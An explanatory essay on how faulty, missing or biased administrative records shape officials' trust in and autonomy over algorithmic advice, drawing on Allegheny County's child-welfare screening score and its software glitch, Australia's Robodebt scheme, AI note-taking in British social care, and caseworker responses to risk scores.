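# How the quality of input data affects trust and autonomy in algorithm-assisted official decisions

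## How algorithmic advice reaches an official, and what trust and autonomy mean here

Public bodies increasingly give caseworkers, police officers and judges advice about the people whose cases they decide. The advice is a score, flag or recommendation that a computer system works out mainly from administrative records, and the official then makes the decision. Agencies keep those records for their own purposes, such as paying a benefit, running a court or logging a report to social services. Some entries are wrong or years old, and much of what matters in a case is never recorded. How far officials can sensibly trust the advice, and how free they are to depart from it, therefore depends partly on what other people entered into other systems long before the decision.

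For example, a neighbour might ring a child-protection hotline to report that two children next door are often alone in the evenings. The worker who answers has the caller's account, a file on the family and a score from 1 to 20. She must decide whether to send an investigator ("screen in" the call) or close it ("screen out"). American hotlines take more than four million calls a year about possible abuse or neglect, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). A call often contains too little information to determine whether a child is at risk, so many jurisdictions also let workers search criminal-history and public-assistance databases. The score condenses data from such databases into one number. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used such a score since August 2016, and this example follows its design.

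### From an event to a stated reason

The path to algorithmic advice begins with an event in a family, which someone may or may not record. For example, a police officer files a report or a benefits clerk enters a payment, but neither does so for the hotline. The hotline worker controls only her own notes on the call.

Next, data staff and developers turn the records into model inputs. They choose which databases to link, decide how to match records to the people named in the call, and convert the records into numbers, such as a count of earlier referrals or a yes-or-no entry for a criminal case. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) lists the Allegheny model's inputs as demographics, past contact with child welfare, use of public benefits, criminal justice involvement and behavioural health, for everyone connected to the report.

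Getting from inputs to a score is arithmetic. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018) describes more than 100 factors for each child, combined by logistic regression. In a logistic regression every factor x has a fixed weight b. The system multiplies each factor by its weight, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

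The 2018 version estimated the chance that the agency would remove the child from home within two years if the worker screened the call in, and the chance that somebody would report the child again within two years if the worker screened it out. The tool then sorted these probabilities into twenty equal-sized groups, so a score of 20 puts a child in the top 5% for predicted risk but does not by itself give the probability of either event. Developers fit the weights to past cases, and managers choose what to predict. Removals and repeat calls are actions by agencies and callers, so they are only proxies for harm to a child. Allegheny County's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, nevertheless describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood that a child will experience harm.

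Someone also has to decide what the official sees. Allegheny's designers showed workers a single number, the highest score across both forecasts and all the children in the report. A worker who saw a 17 could not tell from the score alone which child or forecast had produced it. The designers withheld the score when there was too little information. When the removal score reached 18, they added a "mandatory screen-in" label, which required the worker to get a supervisor's approval to close the call.

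The worker decides only at this point. The file behind the score can hold hundreds of data elements, more than anyone can consider during a shift of calls, so the county wanted a score. She considers the score along with the call and whatever she has had time to read, then decides and writes down her reasons. She controls how those reasons are worded and can vouch for what the caller said. But if the score swayed her, part of the reason is in weights she has never seen and records she may not have opened.

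*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) describes this division of control using two roles. A strategic decision-maker, such as a politician or regulator, picks the algorithm to reach a social goal. A practical decision-maker, here the caseworker, reviews its recommendations and makes the final decision. A person's full state S yields observed features X and a remainder H that the features leave out. The algorithm computes a prediction P from X alone, then uses P to recommend a treatment T̃. The caseworker, who knows P, T̃ and some part of H, then picks the actual treatment T.

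H contains the unobservables, which are facts relevant to the outcome that the model doesn't have. In an employment office deciding who gets a training course, X might include age, gender and care duties, while H might include a job offer that the claimant mentioned at the desk. An official can use H deliberately, by acting on the job offer, or unknowingly, by letting a claimant's race influence the decision. This gap in the data is the best reason to keep a human in the process, but it also leaves room for that person's prejudices. Tschiatschek and colleagues point out that if nothing limits the officials, the people who chose the algorithm have no control over what it achieves. Defaults and supervisor sign-offs can provide such limits.

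Under full automation, the recommendation T̃ takes effect without anyone choosing T. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, observe that in high-stakes areas of government, algorithms mostly aid a human decision-maker. The line between advice and automation is not sharp, because advice that staff always follow has become the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held this in 2023 in a case about a German credit score, which Barot (2024) discusses in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*.

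### What counts as good data

In *Beyond accuracy*, Wang and Strong (1996) surveyed people who use data and concluded that part of its quality depends on the task at hand. This is a broader view than that of people who manage databases, who tend to equate quality with accuracy. Governments have largely adopted the broader view. The Government of Canada's *Guidance on Data Quality* (2024), written partly to support its directive on automated decisions, lists nine dimensions and allows that data can be fit for purpose without meeting all nine equally. Four of these dimensions matter most to an official deciding a single case.

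Accuracy is the degree to which data describe what they are meant to represent. The UK government's *Meet the data quality dimensions* gives the example of a housing benefit claimant whose circumstances have changed. The old entry was true when a clerk made it but may now support the wrong payment. Completeness means having all the data a particular use requires. A patient record with no email address is complete enough for treatment, but one with no allergy information is not. A record with every field filled in can still be wrong. Timeliness concerns the delay between the period that data describe and when they can be used. A hospital needs current figures to allocate beds, but last quarter's will do for planning. Relevance is how well the data serve the decision. A record of an eviction ten years ago might help a housing officer but be of little use in judging whether two children are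 safe tonight.

The dimensions overlap, as noted in the Canadian guidance. The housing benefit example could fit just as well under timeliness, and the exact classification matters little.

It matters much more whether a fault is in the data about one case or in the data used to build the model. If a database query wrongly returns zero for a father's past convictions, his family's score may be wrong while the next family's is fine, and a worker who opens the file has some chance of noticing. This kind of fault occurred in Allegheny's live system. Allegheny's developers trained their model on referrals from April 2010 to July 2014, and the tool went live in August 2016. If practice changed in between, or if the old records covered some kinds of family much better than others, the model's weights are wrong for every later case that resembles the badly covered ones. The score can then be wrong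 even when the family's file is accurate, so the worker has no false entry to notice. Fixing this requires a new model, while a clerk can correct an error in a single case record in an afternoon.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Researchers mostly use one of two definitions of trust. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined it in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does, whether or not one can monitor that party. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, treats it as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one is vulnerable to it. *Trust Us* combines the two by proposing that people weigh this attitude against the risk they perceive, and that this produces the willingness to be vulnerable. For an official, trust means being willing to depend on advice that he or she cannot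 fully check.

Either way, trust requires something to be at stake. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a loan officer with a computed credit score, who can trust the score only because it might be wrong and the borrower might default. The hotline worker answers for her mistakes, but unlike at the bank, most of the risk falls on a child or on a family that did nothing wrong, and they have no say in how far she trusts the number.

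A system is trustworthy if it does what people count on it to do. Whether people trust it is a separate matter, since they can trust a poor system or distrust a good one. Jacovi and colleagues argue that one should always ask what a person trusts the system to do, and they illustrate this with two models that are each right half the time. Nobody should trust the one that errs at random, but users who know the pattern in the other's errors can sensibly trust it on the kinds of case where it does well. This is the idea behind calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the advice is in the case at hand. On the hotline, errors might depend on whether a family's records are full and recent, which would help the worker only if somebody told them.

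Lee and See distinguish calibration, the match between a person's trust and what a system can do, from resolution, which is how finely that trust varies with the system's performance. Resolution is neglected, but data quality makes it important because a worker who places the same middling trust in every score may be about right on average and still believe inaccurate scores.

Reliance is what the official does with the advice. Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it, since people also run short of time or find a tool too much trouble to use. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust highly. Trust and reliance can also differ for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more but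 relied more on AI, which was easier to approach.

An official can also trust a score and have good reasons not to follow it. Suppose a call gets a high risk score of 18 and the worker believes it, but an investigator visited the family last week over the same complaint and found a grandmother looking after the children. The worker asks her supervisor to let her close the call. Or suppose the score is a low 3 and she believes that too, but the caller has just seen a child with a fresh burn. She screens the call in. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that predicted risk is one factor in deciding whether to investigate, alongside resources, recent investigations and what the caller said, so trusting a tool is different from adhering to it.

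This complicates a common way of measuring reliance. Raees and Papangelis describe over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, which works well when a task has a known right answer. But a risk score can be correct as a forecast and still point to the wrong action. An agency therefore can't measure distrust just by counting overrides, meaning decisions that depart from the advice.

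### Discretion, autonomy and two kinds of bias

Discretion is the freedom that rules and superiors leave an official to choose between outcomes. It varies even within one office. According to Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), staff must investigate one legal class of referral regardless of their own judgment, but may screen out another, which includes reports of neglect, truancy or parental drug use. The neighbour's call would probably belong to the second class. Molander, Grimen and Eriksen (2012), in *Professional Discretion and Accountability in the Welfare State*, add that discretion is also a way of reasoning, so an agency can try to improve how officials think as well as limit what they may do.

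Decision autonomy is an official's real ability to reach a judgement based on reasons he or she has examined, and to act on it. This requires more than permission, so a worker may have wide discretion but little autonomy. For example, the rules may let her contest a score of 18, but she has only a few minutes, cannot see which records produced it, and knows that her supervisor is tired of requests. Wrong or missing data reduce her autonomy even when she has time, because she cannot examine a reason based on a record she has no way to check.

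The supervisor's patience matters more than one might think. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who has a limited number of overrides to spend over a run of cases. Let V(τ, k) be the best total welfare she can expect with τ cases and k overrides left. She should override the present recommendation only if the gain Δ from doing so satisfies

Δ ≥ V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

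The right-hand side is the value of keeping the override. With two cases left and one override, she should use it now only if the gain is at least what she would expect, on average, from having it for the last case. The model is a simplification, since real offices rarely hand out a fixed number of overrides. But it shows how an official can rationally accept advice she thinks is wrong because she is saving her objection for a worse case.

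Officials also make less rational errors. One is automation bias, which means following automated advice despite available information that it is wrong. In an error of omission, the official fails to act because the system raised no flag. For example, the caller mentions the burn, but the worker closes the call because the score is 3. In an error of commission, the official acts on bad advice despite evidence against it, such as sending an investigator because the score is 19 when the file plainly mixes up two men with the same name. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting algorithmic advice that would have improved the decision. People are prone to it after seeing a system make mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly studied automation bias in diagnostic tasks with a knowable answer, such as finding a fault in a cockpit, and aversion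 in forecasting, where even a very good model will often be wrong. Hotline screening is largely forecasting, so the cockpit findings may not fully apply to it.

Whether an official's decision shows automation bias or algorithm aversion depends on what she could have known. If a worker follows a score that rests on a false conviction record, and nothing in the call or the file contradicts the record, she has made a bad decision without any automation bias. Urging her to think more critically would not have helped, because she needed a correct record or some sign that this one was doubtful. Likewise, if a worker discounts a score because she knows that the family moved to the county last month and that its databases hold almost nothing on them, she is adjusting her trust to the quality of the data, which is not algorithm aversion.

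## How faulty records become faulty advice

A fault in a record reaches the hotline worker as part of the score the model produces. How much the fault changes the score depends on the kind of fault and the weight the model gives to the entry.

A small invented model makes this easier to follow. Suppose a county predicts harm to a child from two inputs, the number of earlier reports about the child and whether the child has ever lived in foster care (1 for yes, 0 for no):

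log-odds of harm = −2.0 + 0.4 × earlier reports + 1.5 × earlier placement

Log-odds are the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of harm, and the logistic formula in the previous section turns them back into p. A child with three reports and one placement has log-odds of −2.0 + 1.2 + 1.5 = 0.7, which is a probability of 67%. If the database returns zeros for both inputs for the same child, only the −2.0 remains and the probability is 12%. In both cases the screen shows one number, with no sign of whether the search came back empty.

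Lesser faults move the same child's score by smaller amounts:

| What happens to the record | Inputs to the model | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 3 reports, 1 placement | 0.7 | 67% |
| A clerk enters one report twice | 4 reports, 1 placement | 1.1 | 75% |
| The latest report has not reached the database | 2 reports, 1 placement | 0.3 | 57% |
| The placement goes onto another child's file | 3 reports, 0 placements | −0.8 | 31% |
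| The database returns zeros | 0 reports, 0 placements | −2.0 | 12% |

A wrong value, such as the double entry, changes the predicted probability most when that probability is near 50%, where the logistic curve is steepest. Removing one report lowers the probability from 67% to 57% for this child, but only from 17% to 12% for a child with a single report and no placement.

A zero can mean either that somebody looked and found nothing or that nobody could look. Allegheny County withholds the score when there is too little information, but this rule works only if the software can detect that information is missing, and a file full of zeros looks complete. An explanation of the score would not expose the fault either, because it would correctly attribute the 12% to the absence of earlier reports.

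The late report in the table is a mild case of outdated data, because it will eventually be added to the database. An old entry that nobody removes is worse. If a man with a violent record moved out two years ago and the database still lists him in the household, his record can raise every score the family gets until someone corrects the address.

Joining a record to the wrong person can make two scores wrong. If a foster care placement is recorded under the wrong child, the score of the child who was actually placed drops to 31%. If the other child also has three reports but never lived in foster care, that child's score rises from 31% to 67%.

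Wrongly joined records become harder to trace when many agencies share their databases. The European Union is connecting large systems in which different countries enter records on travellers, visa applicants and asylum seekers. *Governance of Automated Decision-Making and EU Law* (Hofmann and Pflücke, 2024) includes a chapter on two of the tools. The Multiple-Identity Detector compares identity records across the databases, and ETIAS, a travel authorisation system for visitors who don't need a visa, combines an automated risk assessment with a manual one. The detector may fail to connect two records of one person if a consulate and a border post transliterate the same Arabic name differently. It may also connect two people who share a name and a date of birth, making an honest traveller look like someone with two identities. Even a rule that erred once in ten thousand comparisons would produce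 a hundred errors in a million. The officer who checks a link may work in a different country from the people who entered the records and have no easy way to reach them.

### What caseworkers leave out

Correcting typing errors in a record does not recover facts that nobody wrote down. Child-welfare agencies typically keep two kinds of record about a family: a structured risk assessment, in which the caseworker scores a fixed list of factors, and casenotes, in which she describes what happened in her own words. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (2022) found significant inconsistencies between casenotes and the scores from a risk assessment called WARM. Agencies introduced such assessments for caseworkers to use alongside their own judgement. Algorithms now use two decades of the resulting data, but they receive the scores without that judgement.

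Saxena, Moon and Guha (2023), in *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes*, looked for what easily counted factors leave out. They found that the child-welfare system itself poses considerable risk to families, because caseworkers watch parents too closely and parents have little say in decisions. They also found that risk changes over time as other factors strengthen or weaken it. For example, a form might record that a mother missed two appointments but have no box to show that the agency booked both during her shifts. A model built on that form would then treat the missed appointments as neglect, even though the agency's scheduling caused them.

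Giving the model the notes as well does not necessarily improve its predictions. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (2024) tested this with records from a US agency. It trained models on two common risk assessments, with and without the casenotes, to predict how children who did not return to their birth parents eventually left the system. Neither the risk scores nor the notes could predict this, although the notes did contain information about the families' circumstances. This is a narrow outcome at one agency, so the result doesn't show that hotline scores are useless, but it does give reason to doubt that a computer can simply extract the missing context from the notes. Saxena and colleagues also warn that casenotes have their own biases, which makes sense because a note is one caseworker's account of a parent who may never have read it.

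### Errors that lean one way

If clerks occasionally mistype a count, some families' scores come out too high and others too low. Across thousands of families these random errors roughly cancel out in the average, but the affected families still have wrong scores. Random errors in the data used to build a model also tend to shrink the weight of the input they affect, because a noisy count usually predicts less well than a true one.

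Systematic errors push the scores of a whole group in the same direction, and collecting more data of the same kind does not cancel them. Uneven use of public services produces such errors. Suppose two mothers have equally severe depression. One gets treatment at a public clinic and claims benefits, and each contact leaves an entry that a county can link to her children. The other pays a private therapist and leaves no entry. A model that counts such entries as signs of risk will score the first family higher, even if everything in its file is accurate. The error comes from the second family's file, where a zero means only that the county has no information. Frequent contact also gives staff more chances to report a family, which leads to more contact. Some records may help a family, such as proof that a parent finished treatment, but a model that mostly counts problems will usually score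 well-documented families as higher risk.

The outcome that a model predicts can have the same defect. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* describes an American health care algorithm that used predicted costs to decide which patients needed extra help. Black patients often cost less than white patients with similar needs, so even with accurate billing records, the algorithm could put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black ones.

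Another problem, called selective labels, is that agencies often learn the outcome of a case only if an official chose to act. A label is the recorded outcome that developers use to train a model. Hotline workers, for example, learn what an investigator would find in a home only if they send one. Suppose a hundred calls look identical in the databases. Workers send investigators on forty of them, mostly those where the caller sounded frightened, and twenty of those forty calls lead to a child entering foster care. If workers had also sent investigators to the other sixty homes, six more children would have entered foster care. The true placement rate for such calls is therefore 26%, but developers have outcomes only for the forty, so their model predicts a 50% chance of placement for every such call.

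In symbols, where Y = 1 means a removal and X stands for the recorded inputs, the data give

P(Y = 1 | X, screened in)

while the next worker needs P(Y = 1 | X), the chance before anyone has decided. The two are sure to match only if, among calls with the same X, the decision to investigate had nothing to do with the likely outcome. But that would mean that the workers' judgement added nothing to the databases. So the better the workers are at picking up what the records miss, the further off the model can be.

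Statisticians can correct for some of this by giving more weight to investigated cases that resemble the ones workers usually close. This requires outcomes for at least a few such cases, a condition known as positivity, so it fails for any kind of call that workers always close. *Leveraging Expert Consistency* proposes using workers' past decisions as labels where they appear to agree consistently, and observed outcomes elsewhere. In data from a child-maltreatment hotline, this significantly improved precision on cases that workers treated as high-risk but a model trained on removals did not. However, the method relies on consistent workers being right. They may only share a prejudice, and no one can tell which from the data alone. Investigations can also change the outcome. If a visit leads to help and the child stays safely at home, the family enters the training data as one where nothing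 bad happened.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is a clear case of an agency using an average in place of actual figures. The scheme used only division and subtraction, not prediction. It was closer to full automation than to advice, although staff still had to review the results and answer for them.

The scheme depended on two sets of records. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the Department of Human Services, which ran the welfare agency Centrelink, sent files to the tax office on people who had received a payment, had an outstanding debt, or were the partner of someone in either group. The tax office matched these files to the earnings that employers had reported and returned the results. Employers reported a total for the financial year, or for some period within it, but welfare law bases each fortnightly payment on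 what the person earned in that fortnight.

The software filled this gap by spreading the yearly total evenly across all 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work, claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no earnings. Her yearly total is A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight. Because she reported zero, the software treats that A$500 as undeclared income in every fortnight of her claim. If the rules let her earn A$150 a fortnight before cutting her benefit by 50 cents for each further dollar (figures chosen for simplicity), she appears to owe 13 × A$175 = A$2,275, when in fact she owes nothing. The tax record has the correct total but doesn't show when she earned it.

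This student's year was not unusual. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, analysed government data for the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme. According to ANU Reporter's *income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he found that almost no recipients with income had completely stable earnings. He writes in Austaxpolicy that averaging suits students particularly badly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

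Officials had evidence of the problem before the launch. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes internal tests from late 2014. When staff averaged the earnings in one year's cases, 94% came out as overpayments, though this doesn't prove much because the department had picked these cases for having two sets of records that disagreed. A summary covering three years recorded that averaging increased debts by 13.06%, which is a sign of systematic error. In November 2014 a policy adviser in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the rules, warned that averaging was not consistent with the law and that the debts could be wrong. He could not see how an official could validly decide the amount of a debt this way. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging.

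Averaging was decades old, but compliance officers had used it in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement, when they could not get fortnightly details. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the Royal Commission's overview, a mismatch with tax data before 2015 led only to an inquiry. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply more specific pay details. The department reviewed about 20,000 files a year in this way. By late 2016 it was sending 20,000 notices a week. Recipients had to disprove the figures themselves, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

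Other faults added to the problems caused by averaging. The software sometimes treated two versions of an employer's name as different firms and counted the earnings twice. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared. Notices went to old addresses or to online accounts that people had stopped checking. When people did not reply, the software averaged their earnings as if they had no objection, which is like storing a missing value as zero. Only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department could have expected many people not to reply. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts from averaged earnings against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme.

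Staff who dealt with the results had little to check them against. In *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*, Bannister reports the testimony of Luke Baker, who reviewed contested decisions between 2014 and 2017. Under Robodebt, debts arrived without the explanation that the debt team had previously sent, and nobody trained reviewers to assess averaged debts. When Baker raised concerns, superiors told him that the system was working as intended. Another employee, whom the Royal Commission called Ms Smith, received a formal caution after passing on her worries, and the agency stopped her from serving customers with debt problems. Baker was still a reviewer by title, but he had little decision autonomy because he didn't have the reasons behind a debt and his superiors wouldn't listen. These employees distrusted the figures but could not get anyone to act on their concerns,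 so the problem was not automation bias on their part.

The software also could not make exceptions. The Royal Commission described it as a set of extremely rigid rules that could only perform defined actions on the data received, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady fortnightly income over the same period. The government stopped relying on averages alone that November. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" and that its results were often inaccurate. The commission's 57 recommendations included genuine consultation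 with frontline staff on new programmes, publication of the rules behind automated decisions, and a body with the power to audit those decisions.

In 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman during a 2017 investigation. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026.

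Some payslips still don't show when a person worked. *High Court clarifies income apportionment rules in youth allowance debt case* (Dino, 2026) describes a grocery worker whose weekly payslips gave his total hours and pay but not the days he worked. He had also mistakenly reported his net pay instead of his gross pay. He argued that officials had to ignore income they could not assign to the fortnight in which he earned it. The High Court disagreed and held that they must count it in the fortnight in which they can establish he received it. This rule can still put earnings in a different fortnight from the work, but it ties them to an actual payment, whereas averaging can assign income to fortnights in which a person neither worked nor got paid.

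### Case notes written by AI

Robodebt's designers worked with data supplied by employers and claimants, but social workers in Britain now also use software that writes part of the record. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools in social* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) describes tools that record a care assessment, transcribe it and summarise it into a standard template. The British charity CARE, describing research by the Ada Lovelace Institute in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports that 85 local authorities use AI transcription in social care. The institute's Imogen Parker argues in *Scribe and prejudice* (2026) that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with the people in their care, but that poorly reviewed output could have serious consequences.

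Some of the errors are easy to spot, such as the "gibberish" that CARE mentions. Others are harder to spot, such as the false warnings of suicidal thoughts that CARE reports in official records. A reader can see that a field is blank, but an invented detail in a well-written summary looks like something the social worker heard. Suppose a mother mentions that her nephew once lived in foster care, and the summary attributes this to her son. If her son has three earlier reports and no placement, the model at the start of this section would give him 67% instead of 31%. A summary can also leave out a remark that explained the rest of the conversation, and the reader won't see that anything is missing.

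It is unclear how often this happens, because finding out requires comparing many recordings with the finished notes. Much depends on how carefully social workers check the drafts. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the Ada Lovelace study's finding that social workers take full responsibility for what the tools produce but differ widely in how reliable they think the tools are. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that social workers could face professional or legal consequences for mistakes in the notes, and that employers are not fully dealing with the risks.

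A social worker can correct a false sentence in the record of a meeting she attended if she reads the draft that afternoon. A hotline worker who opens the file two years later can't correct it because she wasn't there. If the sentence has since been coded as a 1 in a database and used to calculate a score, she may see only the score.

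## Whether officials notice faulty scores in real work

Workers on Allegheny County's hotline see the score, but they also have the caller's account and can search the county's databases themselves. After the tool went live in August 2016, a software fault showed many workers wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later used the fault to study how much workers relied on the other information, an experiment that would have been unethical to run on purpose. They note that such technical problems are common and that the county was unusually open about this one.

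### The Allegheny glitch

The tool fetched its inputs from the databases in real time, and some queries wrongly returned zeros for counts and yes-or-no entries. The researchers later recalculated every score and compared it with the one the worker had seen. The recalculated score is an imperfect benchmark because a file can change after the call. For instance, if the county later named a different adult as the alleged perpetrator, the recalculation would use the new name.

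The data ran from January 2015 to December 2017, including nineteen months when workers had no score. The researchers left out calls with no displayed score and calls that gave the worker no choice, such as reports of sexual abuse, which the county must investigate. This left 11,802 referrals.

For example, two calls might both display a score of 13, when the recalculated score is 13 for one family and 18 for the other. A worker who looked only at the displayed score would treat the two calls alike. If workers investigate families like the second more often, they must be getting information from somewhere else.

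Workers investigated families more often when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. They also seem to have chosen well, because the agency opened a case for more than half of the underestimated calls they investigated in this range, compared with 15% of the other calls they investigated. Workers investigated calls that belonged in the mandatory range as often as calls that the screen marked as mandatory, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

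Workers corrected less clearly for scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls marked as a mandatory screen-in, and 57% of those marked by mistake. At lower scores, there was no clear sign that they allowed for overestimates. One possible reason is that finding earlier reports in the database gives a worker definite grounds to raise her estimate, but if she finds nothing, she can't be sure that there is nothing to find. Many workers would also rather visit a safe family than miss a child in danger.

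Workers still appear to have taken the tool into account. After its launch, they investigated 71% of calls whose recalculated score was in the mandatory range, up from 58%, while the share of all calls they investigated stayed at about 45%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues discussed the results with county staff and suggested some reasons why workers coped with the faulty scores. The most important is that workers could still open the original records. The glitch affected the queries that fed the model, so a worker who looked up a family's history saw the correct entries even when the model had received zeros. Many workers had also screened calls before the tool existed and knew how to read the raw data. Workers who joined the hotline after the tool was introduced learned the job with a score on the screen and may read files differently.

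The screen also gave no explanation of the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation could have made workers either more or less likely to catch errors. If the screen had listed the inputs, a worker who knew the family well might have noticed that "0 earlier reports" was wrong and reported the fault. Or she might have trusted the list and not opened the file.

If the first possibility is right, workers probably did not detect the glitch itself. They made better decisions about individual families than they would have by following the displayed scores, but a worker could do that without suspecting any error, by giving weight to a frightening call or a long case file.

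### What the longer analysis changed

De-Arteaga and colleagues extended the study in 2022 with a regression on 23,626 referrals, 10,946 of them from after the launch. They compared referrals with the same recalculated score and adjusted for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. After the launch, the displayed score was too low in 53% of referrals, too high in 24% and exactly right in 22%, although most of the errors were small.

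The extended version also gives the numbers behind the mandatory label:

| | Screen showed the label | Screen showed no label |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculated score called for the label | 891 | 1,958 |
| Recalculated score did not call for it | 41 | 8,056 |

The label was missing from 69% of the calls that should have carried it, so workers could have closed those calls without asking anyone. But they investigated them at about the same rate as the calls that showed the label. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most of the displayed scores were still fairly high, and suggest that having the tool may have made workers pay more attention to family history in general.

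Only 41 calls carried the label by mistake. If the 57% in the original paper comes from a similarly small group, its margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, and the difference from 66% could easily be due to chance. In the new regression, by contrast, a mistaken label multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 2.4 compared with similar calls that had no label. This result (p = 0.02) missed the researchers' strict threshold of 0.01, but the families in this group were also less likely to need services after an investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues read this as a hint of automation bias. The two results are compatible, since workers may have resisted mistaken labels somewhat and still followed them too often.

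The finding on low scores held up and became more surprising. Calls whose displayed score was too low were more likely to be investigated than calls with the same recalculated score and a correct display, with odds about 1.7 times as high. If workers had relied on the displayed number, they would have investigated these calls less often. This is probably because the glitch did not affect calls at random. A false zero can only replace something that was in the record, so it would mostly affect families with long files, who may have been at greater risk than even the recalculated score implied. The researchers could partly predict the size of the error from the features of a case, which supports this explanation.

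The study's evidence is limited because the families with wrong scores differed from those with right ones. Nobody managed to reproduce the glitch, so the researchers could not work out which earlier families it would have affected and how workers treated them without a score. The study also judges decisions by whether the agency offered services, which is another official's judgement about the same family and is known only for calls that workers chose to investigate. The evidence is strong that workers did not simply obey the score, but much weaker on how many errors they corrected and how.

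The county has since changed the tool. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Methodology V2* (2019), the version with the glitch ran until November 2018, and its successor used different predictors, a different modelling method and different policies. The tool described in Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal within two years, and no longer forecasts repeat calls. The county's website still presents the tool as part of call screening.

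### Miscalculated sentences in Maryland

Judges in Maryland faced a similar problem, caused by human error rather than a software fault. The people who calculated the recommended sentence under the sentencing guidelines sometimes made mistakes. Bushway, Owens and Piehl used these mistakes in a 2012 study, which De-Arteaga and colleagues describe as the closest to their own. Judges became more lenient when the recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly low, but tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high.

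The hotline workers did roughly the opposite, handling scores that were too low better than scores that were too high. In both places, the official's general leaning may explain which errors went uncorrected. A judge who finds the guidelines harsh will reduce a sentence that is too long and accept one that is too short, whether or not he notices a mistake in either. A hotline worker who prefers to be safe will investigate a doubtful call with a low score and accept a high score. But a general leaning cannot explain why Allegheny's workers treated calls with the same displayed score so differently, because they needed information about the particular family to do that.

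### What caseworkers say about the scores

The Allegheny data contain decisions but not the reasons for them, whereas transcripts are available for Douglas County, Colorado. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed recordings of 41 meetings in which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of possible maltreatment. The county had recently introduced a tool that gives each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal within two years. In a randomised trial, only some teams could see the score. These teams first read the family's history and the new report, reached a provisional decision, and only then looked at the score.

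The caseworkers paid attention to scores near the ends of the scale and mostly disregarded those in the middle. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another found such scores useless because the team had to decide whether to investigate. The screen also displayed the percentage of children removed at each score, which could have helped. Children scoring below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, compared with 35% for children scoring 20. Nobody in the transcripts discussed these percentages.

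Teams accepted an extreme score and moved on if it agreed with their decision. If it disagreed, they usually kept the decision and explained what was wrong with the score. One complaint was that the model gave too much weight to history and did not use the current report. A family with no record could therefore get a low score despite a fresh injury, and a family with a long record could get a high one over something trivial. One team closed a referral with a score of 19 because its worrying entries "are from the past" and the agency had already investigated them.

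Caseworkers also thought that the model gave too much weight to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, and lacked context. They knew which callers tended to be reliable, how divorced parents shared custody, and whether a family already had a social worker. In one case, they believed the score reflected old allegations against a biological parent the child did not stay with overnight.

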